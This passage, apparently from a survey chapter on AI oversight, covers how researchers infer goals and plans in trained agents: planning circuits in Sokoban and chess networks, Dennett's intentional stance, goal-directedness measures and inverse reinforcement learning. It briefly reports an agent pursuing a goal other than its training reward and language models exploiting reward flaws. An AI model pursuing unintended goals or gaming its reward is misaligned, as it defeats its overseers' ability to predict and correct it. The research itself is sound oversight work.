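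Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on another DRC agent in ordinary levels from the hardest available set. Their probe for box movements was over 90% accurate up to 50 steps ahead. Editing the direction of a box changed the agent's behaviour as intended in an average of 49% of cases. The success rate rose to 82.5% when they required only that at least one of the three other directions work, excluding pushes that would obviously get the box stuck. For edits to the agent's own direction, the figures were 7% and 21%. If the researchers stopped editing after imposing a poor plan, the agent usually found a better one and followed it.

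### The circuit behind the plan

The 2024 study distinguishes having a plan from searching for one. An agent searches if it generates several plans, predicts how good each would be, and picks the best. Taufeeque and colleagues found strong evidence of a plan but no sign that the network compared plans by value, and they reported low confidence in this negative result.

A year later, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examined the same network's weights directly. Each layer's 32 numbers per square form 32 grids, called channels, for a total of 96. The researchers inspected all of them and found 59 that record future paths and can be read without a probe. In a "box moves right" channel, for example, activity is high on squares from which the agent will push a box to the right.

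They also worked out much of how the network fills them in:

1. Weights that respond to the picture of the board create short path segments next to boxes, targets and the agent.
2. Other weights, which the researchers call plan extension kernels, lengthen each segment square by square, forward from boxes and backward from targets. They favour going straight over turning.
3. Obstacles produce negative activity. The same kernels carry it back along a path that has run into trouble and erase the path, so that another can take its place.
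4. If two directions compete on a square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

The kernels encode where a move leads, which is part of a task model, although nobody gave the agent one. The third step also provides a mechanism for the changes of plan that Bush and colleagues saw in their examples.

When the researchers erased the stored activity in the 59 path channels, the solve rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. When they cut the connections through which two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active. Strengthening the extension kernels by a factor of 1.4 let an agent trained on 10×10 boards solve a 40×40 level. The researchers found the same kinds of channel and kernel in four other networks they had trained separately. Their account is still partial, since they could not interpret 21 of the channels.

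Direct edits to the path channels also changed behaviour more reliably than edits based on probes. For boxes, direct edits succeeded 86% of the time and probe-based edits 82.5%. For the agent's own movements, the rates were 53% and 21%. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the difference to the probes giving weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. Channels for the agent's movements matter only when it is not pushing a box, which helps explain the weak results in 2024.

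The circuit also shows how a sensible answer to "why not the other route?" can be unfaithful. The agent loses 0.1 reward for each step in Sokoban and tends to take short routes, so a planner would answer that the other route is longer and loses more reward. That answer predicts most of the agent's choices, but it doesn't describe how the network makes them. The activity in the path channels does not reflect a route's length. The network usually picks short routes because they are the first to connect a box with a target, and the researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

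### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess program that normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network has about 109 million parameters and learned to imitate the results of searches by an earlier version. They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one does not, because looking ahead is most likely to matter in these positions.

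The researchers mainly used activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version, such as one with an extra piece, then copied the activity for one square from the altered run into the original run. If the network assigned the right move a much lower probability as a result, the original activity at that square must have carried information the network needed.

The important squares included the one where the player's piece would land on the third move, counting the opponent's reply as the second. Patching that square in a late layer lowered the odds of the correct first move by enough to reduce a 50% probability to about 13%. This effect was more than three times the average of the largest effect on any unrelated square. One connection carries information from this future square back to the square of the first move. Setting the single number for that connection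 to zero had a large effect in over 10% of the puzzles. A probe predicted the third move correctly 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

Jenner and colleagues did not describe the algorithm or test whether the network compares different lines of play. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) followed up with evidence that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, but that this depends heavily on the position.

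A network can also find the right plan and not follow it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) collected 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's middle layers favour the winning move but the final output is a different one. Look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, but the late layers favour safe moves, and the winning move is often a sacrifice. When the researchers shifted activity in a late layer against this preference for safe moves, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

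In 97% of these puzzles, the network's value estimate was higher for the position after the winning move than for the position after the move it chose. The policy and the value estimate also conflicted in the CoinRun agent. An overseer who decodes a plan from the middle of a network therefore has to check whether the later layers act on it.

### Predicting the next actions

Looking inside an agent may not be the best way to predict what it will do next. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) compared two approaches on four Sokoban agents. One gives a prediction program the agent's inner state (its plans or network activity). The other runs the agent's policy in a learned world model and gives the program the result.

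MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly with a world model. DRC has no world model but behaves as if it plans. IMPALA neither plans explicitly nor behaves as if it does. The program had to get all of the next five actions right.

- For MuZero, access to the agent's plan raised accuracy from 40% to 87%. Thinker showed a similar gain.
- For DRC and IMPALA, access to the network's activity gave only a moderate improvement.
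- Simulation worked very well for DRC and IMPALA, and their actions became easier to predict than those of the explicit planners had been from their plans.

Simulation did so well because the learned world model was almost perfect. The researchers then made accurate modelling harder by shrinking the world model, cancelling a quarter of the agent's actions at random, or displaying the agent slightly away from its true position. Predictions from explicit plans generally worsened less than predictions from simulation. A plan can remain informative when the world model used to make it is poor, but an agent in a faulty simulation meets situations unlike any it saw in training and may behave differently.

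The program also had to predict whether the agent would stand on a randomly chosen blue square within five steps. The network activity of DRC and IMPALA did not help with this prediction, probably because the square had no effect on reward, so keeping track of it would not have helped the agent earn more. An overseer may still care about events that don't affect the reward, such as a robot passing close to a person.

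Access to the network's activity improved predictions of future actions about as much for IMPALA as for DRC, although IMPALA shows no sign of planning. Activity that helps predict future actions is therefore not enough to show that a network contains a plan. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that the activity may just describe the current board in a form that is easier to learn from. The case for plans in DRC depends on the later experiments, in which researchers changed the plan and the behaviour changed to match.

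### Who chooses the concepts

A probe can only find what researchers train it to find. Bush and colleagues correctly guessed that the agent would represent its plan as directions on squares. A researcher who starts with the wrong concepts may find nothing and wrongly conclude that there is no plan, or may find a correlate that the network does not use. In the 2024 Sokoban study, a probe for the target that the agent would fill next was moderately accurate, but edits based on it changed the agent's behaviour only 5% of the time on average.

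*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) tests how much this choice matters. Du and Chung gave AI research agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether it forms plans. The agents had no access to the web or to the findings of Bush and colleagues. Du and Chung's own system, which has six agents pursuing separate lines of research, recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 findings. It generally probed for similar concepts but missed the bidirectional search. Other AI research systems recovered between 6 and 19% of the findings. Judging from their records, unsuitable probe targets chosen early on seem to have held back the rest of their work.

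The original paper may have been in the AI models' training data. But the less successful systems used the same models, so memory alone cannot explain the better result. The experiment suggests that finding suitable concepts does not depend on one particular research team, and that a poor first choice of concepts seriously harms the results.

Inspecting every channel, as Taufeeque and colleagues did, reduces the dependence on an initial guess, but people still have to recognise what each channel means. Doing so is feasible with 96 channels laid out like the game board and much harder in a large network.

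### Networks without a game board

Plans are unusually easy to find in the networks that play Sokoban and chess. Both games take place on squares, and both networks keep a separate set of numbers for each square, so a researcher knows where to look for information about a future move. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a more conventional type of network and, in preliminary work, in an agent playing a simple version of Pac-Man, but those tests used grids too. They say it remains unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

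Researchers have begun to use probes outside board games. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) probes driving networks for the car's own plan and for predictions about surrounding vehicles. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes probes for the current subgoal of agents, including a simulated ant that moves continuously rather than from square to square. In different situations, the ant headed towards a blue area whenever the researchers switched on one particular internal control signal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) decodes upcoming moves from a language model. These results weaken the objection that probes work only on board games, but none of them includes a circuit as detailed as the one for Sokoban.

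### From a route to a goal

A decoded plan shows where an agent is heading but doesn't always identify its goal. In an ordinary CoinRun level, where the coin is at the end, a decoded route would be as ambiguous as the agent's behaviour. The same method could reveal, before the agent moved, that its route ignored the coin, but only if the overseer had thought to put the coin somewhere else.

Some researchers have looked for the goal itself. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a maze agent that Koch, Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

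About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 channels, out of 128, whose activity follows the position of the cheese. Raising a single value in one of these channels often sent the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze. The researchers also replaced the activity in all 11 channels with activity from another maze, and checked the agent's preferred move at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The preferred move changed in 40% of mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

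These channels show that the network represents the cheese's position and uses it, but not that reaching the cheese is the network's goal in a given maze. The agent sometimes ignored the edited location, just as it sometimes ignored the real cheese. Three distances, including the distance from the decision point to the cheese, predicted which way the agent would go with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation affects which one it pursues. Moving the real cheese redirected the agent more effectively than editing all 11 channels, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese that the researchers did not find.

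## Goals as descriptions chosen by an observer

Mini and colleagues' maze agent went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others, and its network's internal activity did not indicate a single goal. A better probe might not resolve this on the interpretive view, which holds that an agent has a goal if treating it as pursuing that goal predicts its behavior well.

### Dennett's three stances

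The view comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett describes three ways to predict the next move of a chess computer:

- From the physical stance, the observer works from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. Only this stance predicts breakdowns, for example when nobody has plugged the computer in.
- From the design stance, the observer follows the program's instructions and assumes that the machine works as designed.
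- From the intentional stance, the observer assumes that the computer has certain information and certain goals, and works out the most reasonable move.

The leading chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the code, so an opponent does best with the intentional stance, which means predicting the program's moves by treating it as having beliefs and goals. People predict animals the same way. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, anyone can tell which way it will go.

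For Dennett, a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone's strategy for predicting it. The choice of stance is "pragmatic, and is not intrinsically right or wrong". The same person can take the intentional stance to play against a computer, the design stance to improve it, and the physical stance to repair it.

Some descriptions predict well and others fail, so goals are not arbitrary even though an observer chooses how to describe them. *The intentional stance*, a Lancaster University web page, quotes a later essay in which Dennett writes that beliefs and desires describe patterns that persist through many physical variations. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which some philosophers consider obviously real and others consider obviously fictional, though useful. An engineer can use a ship's centre of gravity in calculations without deciding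 whether it is real.

A trained network's desires are hard to infer because the observer has to infer its beliefs at the same time. A mouse that runs towards a cat may not want to avoid cats, or may not know that the cat is there. With living things, the observer can start from what they need to survive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that language models offer no such starting point, so the observer is unsure of both their goals and their beliefs. The training reward is not a reliable substitute, because an agent can learn to pursue something else, as the CoinRun agent did.

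### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice of stance into a calculation. They compare two kinds of description of the same trace. A "device" is a rule that maps inputs directly to actions. An "agent" takes the actions that best achieve some goal, apart from occasional errors. If the observer initially considers the two equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

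P(agent | trace) = P(trace | agent) / [P(trace | agent) + P(trace | device)]

Each probability on the right is a weighted average over many possible goals or many possible rules.

In the experiments, a triangle moved around a grid containing four coloured balloons, which were the candidate goals. The candidate devices determined each move from the previous move and the type of square directly ahead. The error in the table is the negative natural logarithm of the trace's probability under a description, so a lower error means that the description predicted the trace better.

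| What the triangle did | Error as a device | Error as an agent | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | 0.00 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | 0.00 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 1.00 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | 1.00 |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | 1.00 |
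| Moved at random | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |

These results depend on which descriptions the observer allows. The triangle that changed balloons counts as an agent only because the researchers allowed agents to switch goals. Without goal switching, the agent description had an error of 92.1, and the observer would have chosen the device description instead. The triangle that turned at walls had little chance of counting as an agent, because "avoid walls" was not among the candidate goals.

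The comparison can also favour a goal for a network that does no planning. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. This network can play well without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is very short.

### How much a goal improves prediction

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, treat having a goal as a matter of degree. Their measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It is the improvement in prediction that an observer gets from assuming that the agent pursues a given utility function, compared with guessing at random. A utility function gives each outcome a number, as a reward function does, but here the observer proposes it. For an agent with policy π and a utility function U, the definition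 is

MEG_U(π) = max over π* of E_π[Σ_D (log π*(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|))]

D is a decision, Pa_D is the information available when the agent makes it, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. E_π averages over what the agent actually does. The model policies π* cover every level of competence. They consist of the most random policy for each average utility that an agent could achieve. In the tasks studied here, these are the softmax policies used in inverse planning, and the parameter β sets the level of competence.

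Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and moves towards it 90% of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. The best model policy has β = ln 3, which gives a probability of 0.9 to moving towards the cheese and 0.1 to moving away. With logarithms to base 2, the score is

0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 − log₂ 0.5 = −0.47 + 1 = 0.53 bits

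A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit, the maximum with two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the example in the paper, scores 0.28 bits. A mouse that moves *away* from the cheese 90% of the time scores 0.53 bits, the same as one that moves toward it 90% of the time, because its movements are equally predictable from the cheese's location. MacDermott and colleagues note that adding a minus sign to worse-than-random results would distinguish the two cases.

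If the observer has no particular utility function in mind, a program can search for the one that best predicts the agent's behavior. One test used a small grid with a cliff and a policy that was optimal for a reward available on any of four goal squares. The actual reward function scored 18.9 (in natural-log units, over a whole run), but the search found a function that scored 35.4. The policy consistently went to the nearest goal squares, so a function that valued only those squares predicted its behavior better than the full reward function did.

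The observer must also decide which outcomes the utility function may refer to. If the agent's own actions count as outcomes, every policy without randomness can get the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly the actions it takes. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. If the observer leaves out the outcome that matters, the score may be misleadingly low. A low score therefore means a lack of evidence for a goal, which is different from evidence that the agent has none.

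### The thermostat

A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm. If the utility function favours temperatures near the setting, one of these two actions is best at every reading, and the thermostat always takes it. It scores 1 bit per decision, the same as the perfect mouse.

Dennett accepts that someone can take the intentional stance towards a thermostat. Orseau and colleagues place it on a "knife edge", because the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature near the setting". Describing the thermostat by its goal is legitimate, but it has no clear advantage over describing it by its rule.

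Under MEG, a thermostat instead has a goal to a limited degree. The maximum score rises with the number of options, so a chess player choosing among the 20 legal opening moves could score up to 4.3 bits on that move. Calling the thermostat's goal limited is less convincing over a long period, because the scores for separate decisions add up and a thermostat makes a great many. MEG also compares the goal only with random guessing, while Orseau and colleagues compare it with a simple mechanical rule, which is the more relevant alternative for a thermostat.

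The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a "unity condition". An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. The goal of getting food shows what these behaviours have in common, which a physiological account is unlikely to do. A thermostat fails this test because a single mechanism accounts for everything it does.

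### Whether language models use their abilities

A low MEG score can mean that an agent is not pursuing the goal or that it is bad at doing so. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these by measuring how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_able − R_random)

R_actual is the model's average result, R_random is the average result of acting at random, and R_able is the best average result possible with the model's abilities. Suppose towers built by acting at random average 15 cm, the model's towers average 16.5 cm, and the best average possible with its abilities is 17 cm. The score is then (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.75.

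To estimate R_able, the researchers test each ability separately. In one task, a model must build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement contains a random error. In a separate test, the model only estimates the height of one block. The researchers record its errors and simulate which blocks it would choose if it measured as carefully in the tower task. In other tasks, the model divides the blocks into two towers of similar height, and sometimes random errors and irrelevant text interfere while it builds them.

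The researchers tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025, so the results do not describe current models. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then built poorly matched towers without taking them. Conversation length does not fully explain this, since the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers took them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation.

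The score also differs from success at the task. No model was perfect at building two equal towers despite the interference, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high because they did about as well as their separate abilities allowed. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building when that was its only task, but no better than the others at the whole task, so its score was lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests a stable trait, at least for tasks with blocks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they were still well short of what it could have achieved.

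Everitt and colleagues measure only the pursuit of the goal in the prompt. A model trained to keep its answers short may take few measurements because it is pursuing brevity. An overseer cannot tell from a low score what the model is pursuing instead. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* also treats ability as a confounding factor, and adds probes of the model's internal activity.

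### Coarse goals, uncertainty and several agents

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes how well an observer's model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a mouse in a grid with no cheese. No path leads to cheese, so wandering at random does as well as any other strategy, and MEG is zero. They object that zero is also the highest score available there, which makes every mouse in the grid equally goal-directed. This is less of a problem if MEG measures evidence of a goal, because nothing the mouse does in that grid could show whether it wants cheese. They accept that Everitt and colleagues' way of allowing for ability could help with some such cases.

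Coarse descriptions of goals are a harder problem because several can fit the same behavior. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and an observer can always add another condition to the description. The words in a description may also be unclear, such as whether cream cheese counts as cheese or whether gaining legal ownership of cheese counts as obtaining it.

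Prediction itself becomes difficult when there are several agents. Suppose two mice compete for one piece of cheese, and the second sees the first move away from it. The first may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell, and the second mouse's best move depends on which is true. An observer has to model what each mouse expects the other to do. The available methods require assumptions about whether the agents cooperate or compete, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This difficulty matters for AI systems that interact with people and one another.

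Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can find goals inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. This classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can implement the same goal in too many ways for a probe to recognise it. This is weak evidence against the Sokoban results, because those researchers read the activity of a single network as it played and confirmed their reading by changing its behaviour.

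In practice, an overseer can address the problem of coarse goals by testing many of the questions about the mouse, for example by swapping the piece of cheese for another or offering cream cheese. If two descriptions never lead to different predictions, the overseer does not need to choose between them. But a description can always be refined further, so the overseer has to decide which refinements are worth testing.

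*The Veto Variable* (2026) responds to the charge of subjectivity by arguing that a formal measure makes the interpretation explicit, because the observer has to specify the candidate goals. It concedes that a high score shows only that some goal fits the behaviour, not that this goal is the agent's own. Rajcic and Søgaard are themselves open to using such measures as tools if researchers make the assumptions clear. But they would rather study how agents behave in realistic simulations, though they acknowledge that a simulation can become outdated as people find new uses for agents.

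### Which description an overseer needs

Rajcic and Søgaard point out that several goal descriptions can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. An observer who will only run the CoinRun agent in its original levels can use either "get the coin" or "reach the right-hand end", but one who plans to run it in levels with coins elsewhere needs the second. MEG scores from the original levels would not reveal this. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and suggest measuring behaviour after deliberate changes to the environment. However, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that behaviour in one environment only partly determines what an agent will do in another.

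The measure can also make a means look like an end. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if an agent's decisions affect an outcome only through some intermediate state, the agent scores at least as high for that state as for the outcome. For example, a robot that can affect a delivery only by where it leaves the parcel will score at least as high for the parcel's position as for the delivery. An overseer can't learn from a high score for either goal whether the robot would stop if the customer cancelled the order, and would have to test this by cancelling an order.

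Like Dennett's redesigner, an overseer who wants to change the agent, and not just predict it, needs to know its mechanism. Taufeeque and colleagues needed that knowledge to make the Sokoban agent take the longer route.

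## Does behaviour settle which goal an agent has?

An overseer who can only watch an agent may find that several goals explain its behaviour. On the mechanistic view, something in the network may determine which of these goals the agent has. On the interpretive view, if the goals predict the same behaviour in every environment, there is no further fact about which one the agent has. How many goals the overseer can rule out from behaviour depends on which environments they have seen the agent in and what they assume about its competence and beliefs.

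### Inferring a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of finding a reward function that an agent could be maximising, given its policy or a record of its actions. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and searches for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the inverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Every possible assignment of rewards to situations is a candidate, so the observer doesn't need a list of candidate goals.

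Ng and Russell proved that a policy is optimal for a reward function exactly when, in every state, the action it picks leads to at least as much future reward as any other action. Each comparison is a linear inequality, so a program can compute the whole set of reward functions that fit the policy. The set is usually very large, and it always includes a reward of zero everywhere. If every move on the three-by-three grid earned the robot nothing, all routes would be equally good, including the one it took.

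Potential shaping produces many more reward functions that fit. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a to

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the weight on future steps. Suppose γ is 1 and the top-left square of the grid has a potential of 5, while all other squares have a potential of 0. Entering the top-left square now earns the robot 5 more than before, and leaving it earns 5 less. The route up, up, right, right brings −1, +4, −6 and +9, which add up to 6, the same total as under the original rewards. Every other route to the parcel also keeps its total, because a robot that enters the top-left square has to leave it again. An observer who recovered this reward function might think that the robot had a special interest in the top-left square, although its behaviour would be the same without the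 bonus.

Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This picks out a single reward function, but nothing in the behaviour itself favours it over the others that fit.

### The ambiguities that remain

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies every change to the reward function that would leave the observer's data the same, and so establishes exactly how much ambiguity remains when that data is unlimited.

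| What the observer knows | Changes to the reward function that the observer could not detect |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state, from a perfectly rational agent | Any change that keeps the same actions best in every state |
| The full policy of an agent that follows the softmax rule, and how error-prone it is | Potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while its average stays the same |
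| Unlimited runs of that softmax agent | The same changes, and any change to rewards that the agent can never reach |
| How often a noisy judge prefers one stretch of behaviour to another, for every possible pair | Only changes to the rewards for impossible moves |

An agent that makes occasional mistakes reveals more about its goal than a perfect one. A perfect agent's choices show only which action is best, while a softmax agent's choices also show how much better it is, because the agent makes a mistake less often when it would lose more reward. If all the rewards were doubled, a softmax agent with the same α would make fewer mistakes, but a perfect agent would behave the same way.

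The second kind of undetectable change in the softmax row applies when an action has uncertain effects. Suppose moving right works half the time and otherwise lands the robot in the puddle. Rewards of +2 for success and −4 for the puddle average −1, and so do rewards of −1 for both. The robot would act the same in either case, so its behaviour can't show whether its reward is lower for landing in the puddle.

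Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity is harmless if every remaining reward function would lead to the same result. Someone who wants a second robot to do the same job on the same floor can use any reward function in the set. The ambiguity matters when the environment changes. No action in the original grid takes the robot directly from the bottom-left square to the top-right, so its behaviour puts no limit on the reward for that move. If someone installs a conveyor belt that makes the move possible, the inferred reward function could give it any value.

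Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. Wherever an action has different effects in a new environment, we can choose any average reward for it and find a reward function that gives that average while still fitting the original behaviour perfectly. The proof relies on rewards that can depend on the state an action leads to. If the observer can assume that rewards depend only on the current state and the action, this particular ambiguity disappears.

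Newer methods have to work around the same problem. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) notes that the reward function stays ambiguous whichever rule one assumes the agent follows, and that existing methods either pick one candidate reward function arbitrarily or choose a policy that does well on average across the candidates. *IR³* (2026) uses inverse reinforcement learning to detect language models that have learned to exploit flaws in their reward. It trains a separate network to score one response from the trained model above several from the model before training. The paper accepts that other reward functions could produce the same policy, and aims for one that accounts for how training changed the model's responses.

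### A rational agent and its opposite

So far, we have assumed that the observer knows how the agent turns a reward function into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by a pair (p, R), where R is its reward function and p is its planner. A planner is any procedure that turns a reward function into a policy, even if that policy scores poorly on the reward function. A pair explains a policy π if p(R) = π.

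For any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy when given that reward function. The robot's trip to the parcel, for example, has at least four explanations.

| What the robot wants | How it chooses its actions |
|---|---|
| To reach the parcel at little cost (R) | It picks the best plan |
| To avoid the parcel and make as many moves as possible (−R) | It picks the worst plan |
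| To make exactly the moves it makes | It takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Nothing (a reward of zero) | It follows a fixed policy, whatever the reward |

The usual way to choose between explanations that fit equally well is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and argue that it does not help here:

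1. A very short program can compute the policy from any pair that explains it, by applying the planner to the reward function. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A very short program can also build the last two explanations in the table from the policy. They are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.
3. Turning the first explanation into the second only means adding two minus signs, so these two are about equally simple.
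4. A realistic explanation of a person's behaviour has to include how strong each of the person's biases is. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Details like these add information that the policy alone does not contain, so the realistic explanation is more complex than the empty ones.

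The first three steps follow mathematically if the programming language can express these simple operations briefly. The fourth is a conjecture, which the researchers support with evidence that people from different cultures, and even the same person at different times, disagree about what is rational.

Watching an agent in more environments doesn't settle which goal it has, because an agent that always picks the worst plan for the reward function −R behaves in every environment just like one that always picks the best plan for R. This is harmless if the inferred goal is only used to predict the agent, but dangerous if someone infers −R and gives it to a competent planner, which would then do the opposite of what the agent did. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that, without any assumption about rationality, every policy has some possible reward function under which it falls short of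 the best achievable reward by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

The argument was about people, whose goals a machine might try to infer and serve. It applies less strongly to a trained network, because an overseer knows something about where the policy came from. Training kept the changes that brought more reward, so an agent that does well in training is unlikely to want the opposite of everything it achieves. But when several goals all earned reward in training, this history doesn't show which one the agent learned, which is the problem in CoinRun.

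### How much modest assumptions help

Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that a few of the assumptions people share about sensible behaviour, together with enough data, will be sufficient to infer goals. People must share such assumptions, because they routinely judge each other's wishes and mistakes and often agree. The researchers mention one promising system that starts by assuming its subject is rational apart from random errors, then adapts when it observes systematic ones.

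Ramírez and Geffner's goal recognition method assumes that β, the strength of the agent's preference for lower-cost plans, is positive. If β could also be negative, an observer could reverse the sign of β and of every cost without changing any probability. Requiring β to be positive rules out this reversed explanation, but it does not help the observer decide between the parcel and the corner.

An assumption about rationality can also be wrong. For example, the softmax model's assumption is wrong when an agent plans badly. A stronger assumption rules out more possible goals, but makes the observer more likely to settle confidently on the wrong one.

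### Choosing the environments

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask what an observer could learn by designing the environments and watching the same agent in each. They ignore differences between reward functions that could never matter to a rational agent, such as adding the same amount to every reward or multiplying all rewards by the same positive number. A reward function that is zero everywhere would fit the results of any number of experiments, so they also assume that the agent cares about something.

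In their example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest route to square x. Perhaps only x has a reward, or perhaps square y, which lies on one of these routes, has a smaller reward and the agent passes through it when this adds no steps. The agent's behaviour in this maze fits both explanations. By moving the walls, the tester can find out that y does have a reward, and then that the agent prefers y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11.

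If the tester can make any action lead anywhere, a simple procedure recovers the whole reward function:

1. Offer the agent a choice between pairs of states, and keep the preferred state from each pair. Repeat with the winners until one state remains, which has the highest reward. Find the state with the lowest reward in the same way.
2. For each remaining state, let the agent either stay there or take a gamble between the best state and the worst.
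3. Change the odds and repeat. If the agent takes a gamble with a 50% chance of the best state but refuses one with a 25% chance, the state's reward lies between a quarter and a half of the way from the lowest reward to the highest.

Each new environment halves the uncertainty about every state's reward. With 100 states, about 20 environments are enough to estimate every reward to within one hundredth of the full range.

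Real testers have less control, so Amin and Singh also simulated one who could only add or remove walls in a 10×10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. When the observer saw only one maze, even the best of many attempts to infer the rewards was off by more than 5 on at least one square. The estimates were better when a program chose each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses a series of tasks to resolve the ambiguity, with the aim of inferring rewards that carry over to new tasks.

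This approach suits trained agents better than people or animals, since a tester with a simulator can run the same network in thousands of altered levels. But the proof assumes that the agent acts optimally in every environment the tester builds. A network may fail in a maze unlike the ones it trained on, and the tester would then mistake a lack of skill for a preference. The procedure also can't detect Armstrong and Mindermann's backwards agent, which would choose the worst state in every comparison and lead the tester to infer −R.

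A well-chosen test can also show whether an agent is indifferent to something or has had no occasion to show a preference. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies this problem when people teach a robot to carry a coffee cup. If the cup passes a laptop at widely varying distances, the person may not care about the laptop or may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. The program looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, tells the person which ones it is unsure about, and asks for new demonstrations that account for them. In a simulation and a study with a real robot arm, this recovered people's preferences better than asking for demonstrations without such guidance. An overseer can use the same signal to decide which features of a trained agent's environment to vary next.

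### When the goal is known but the beliefs are not

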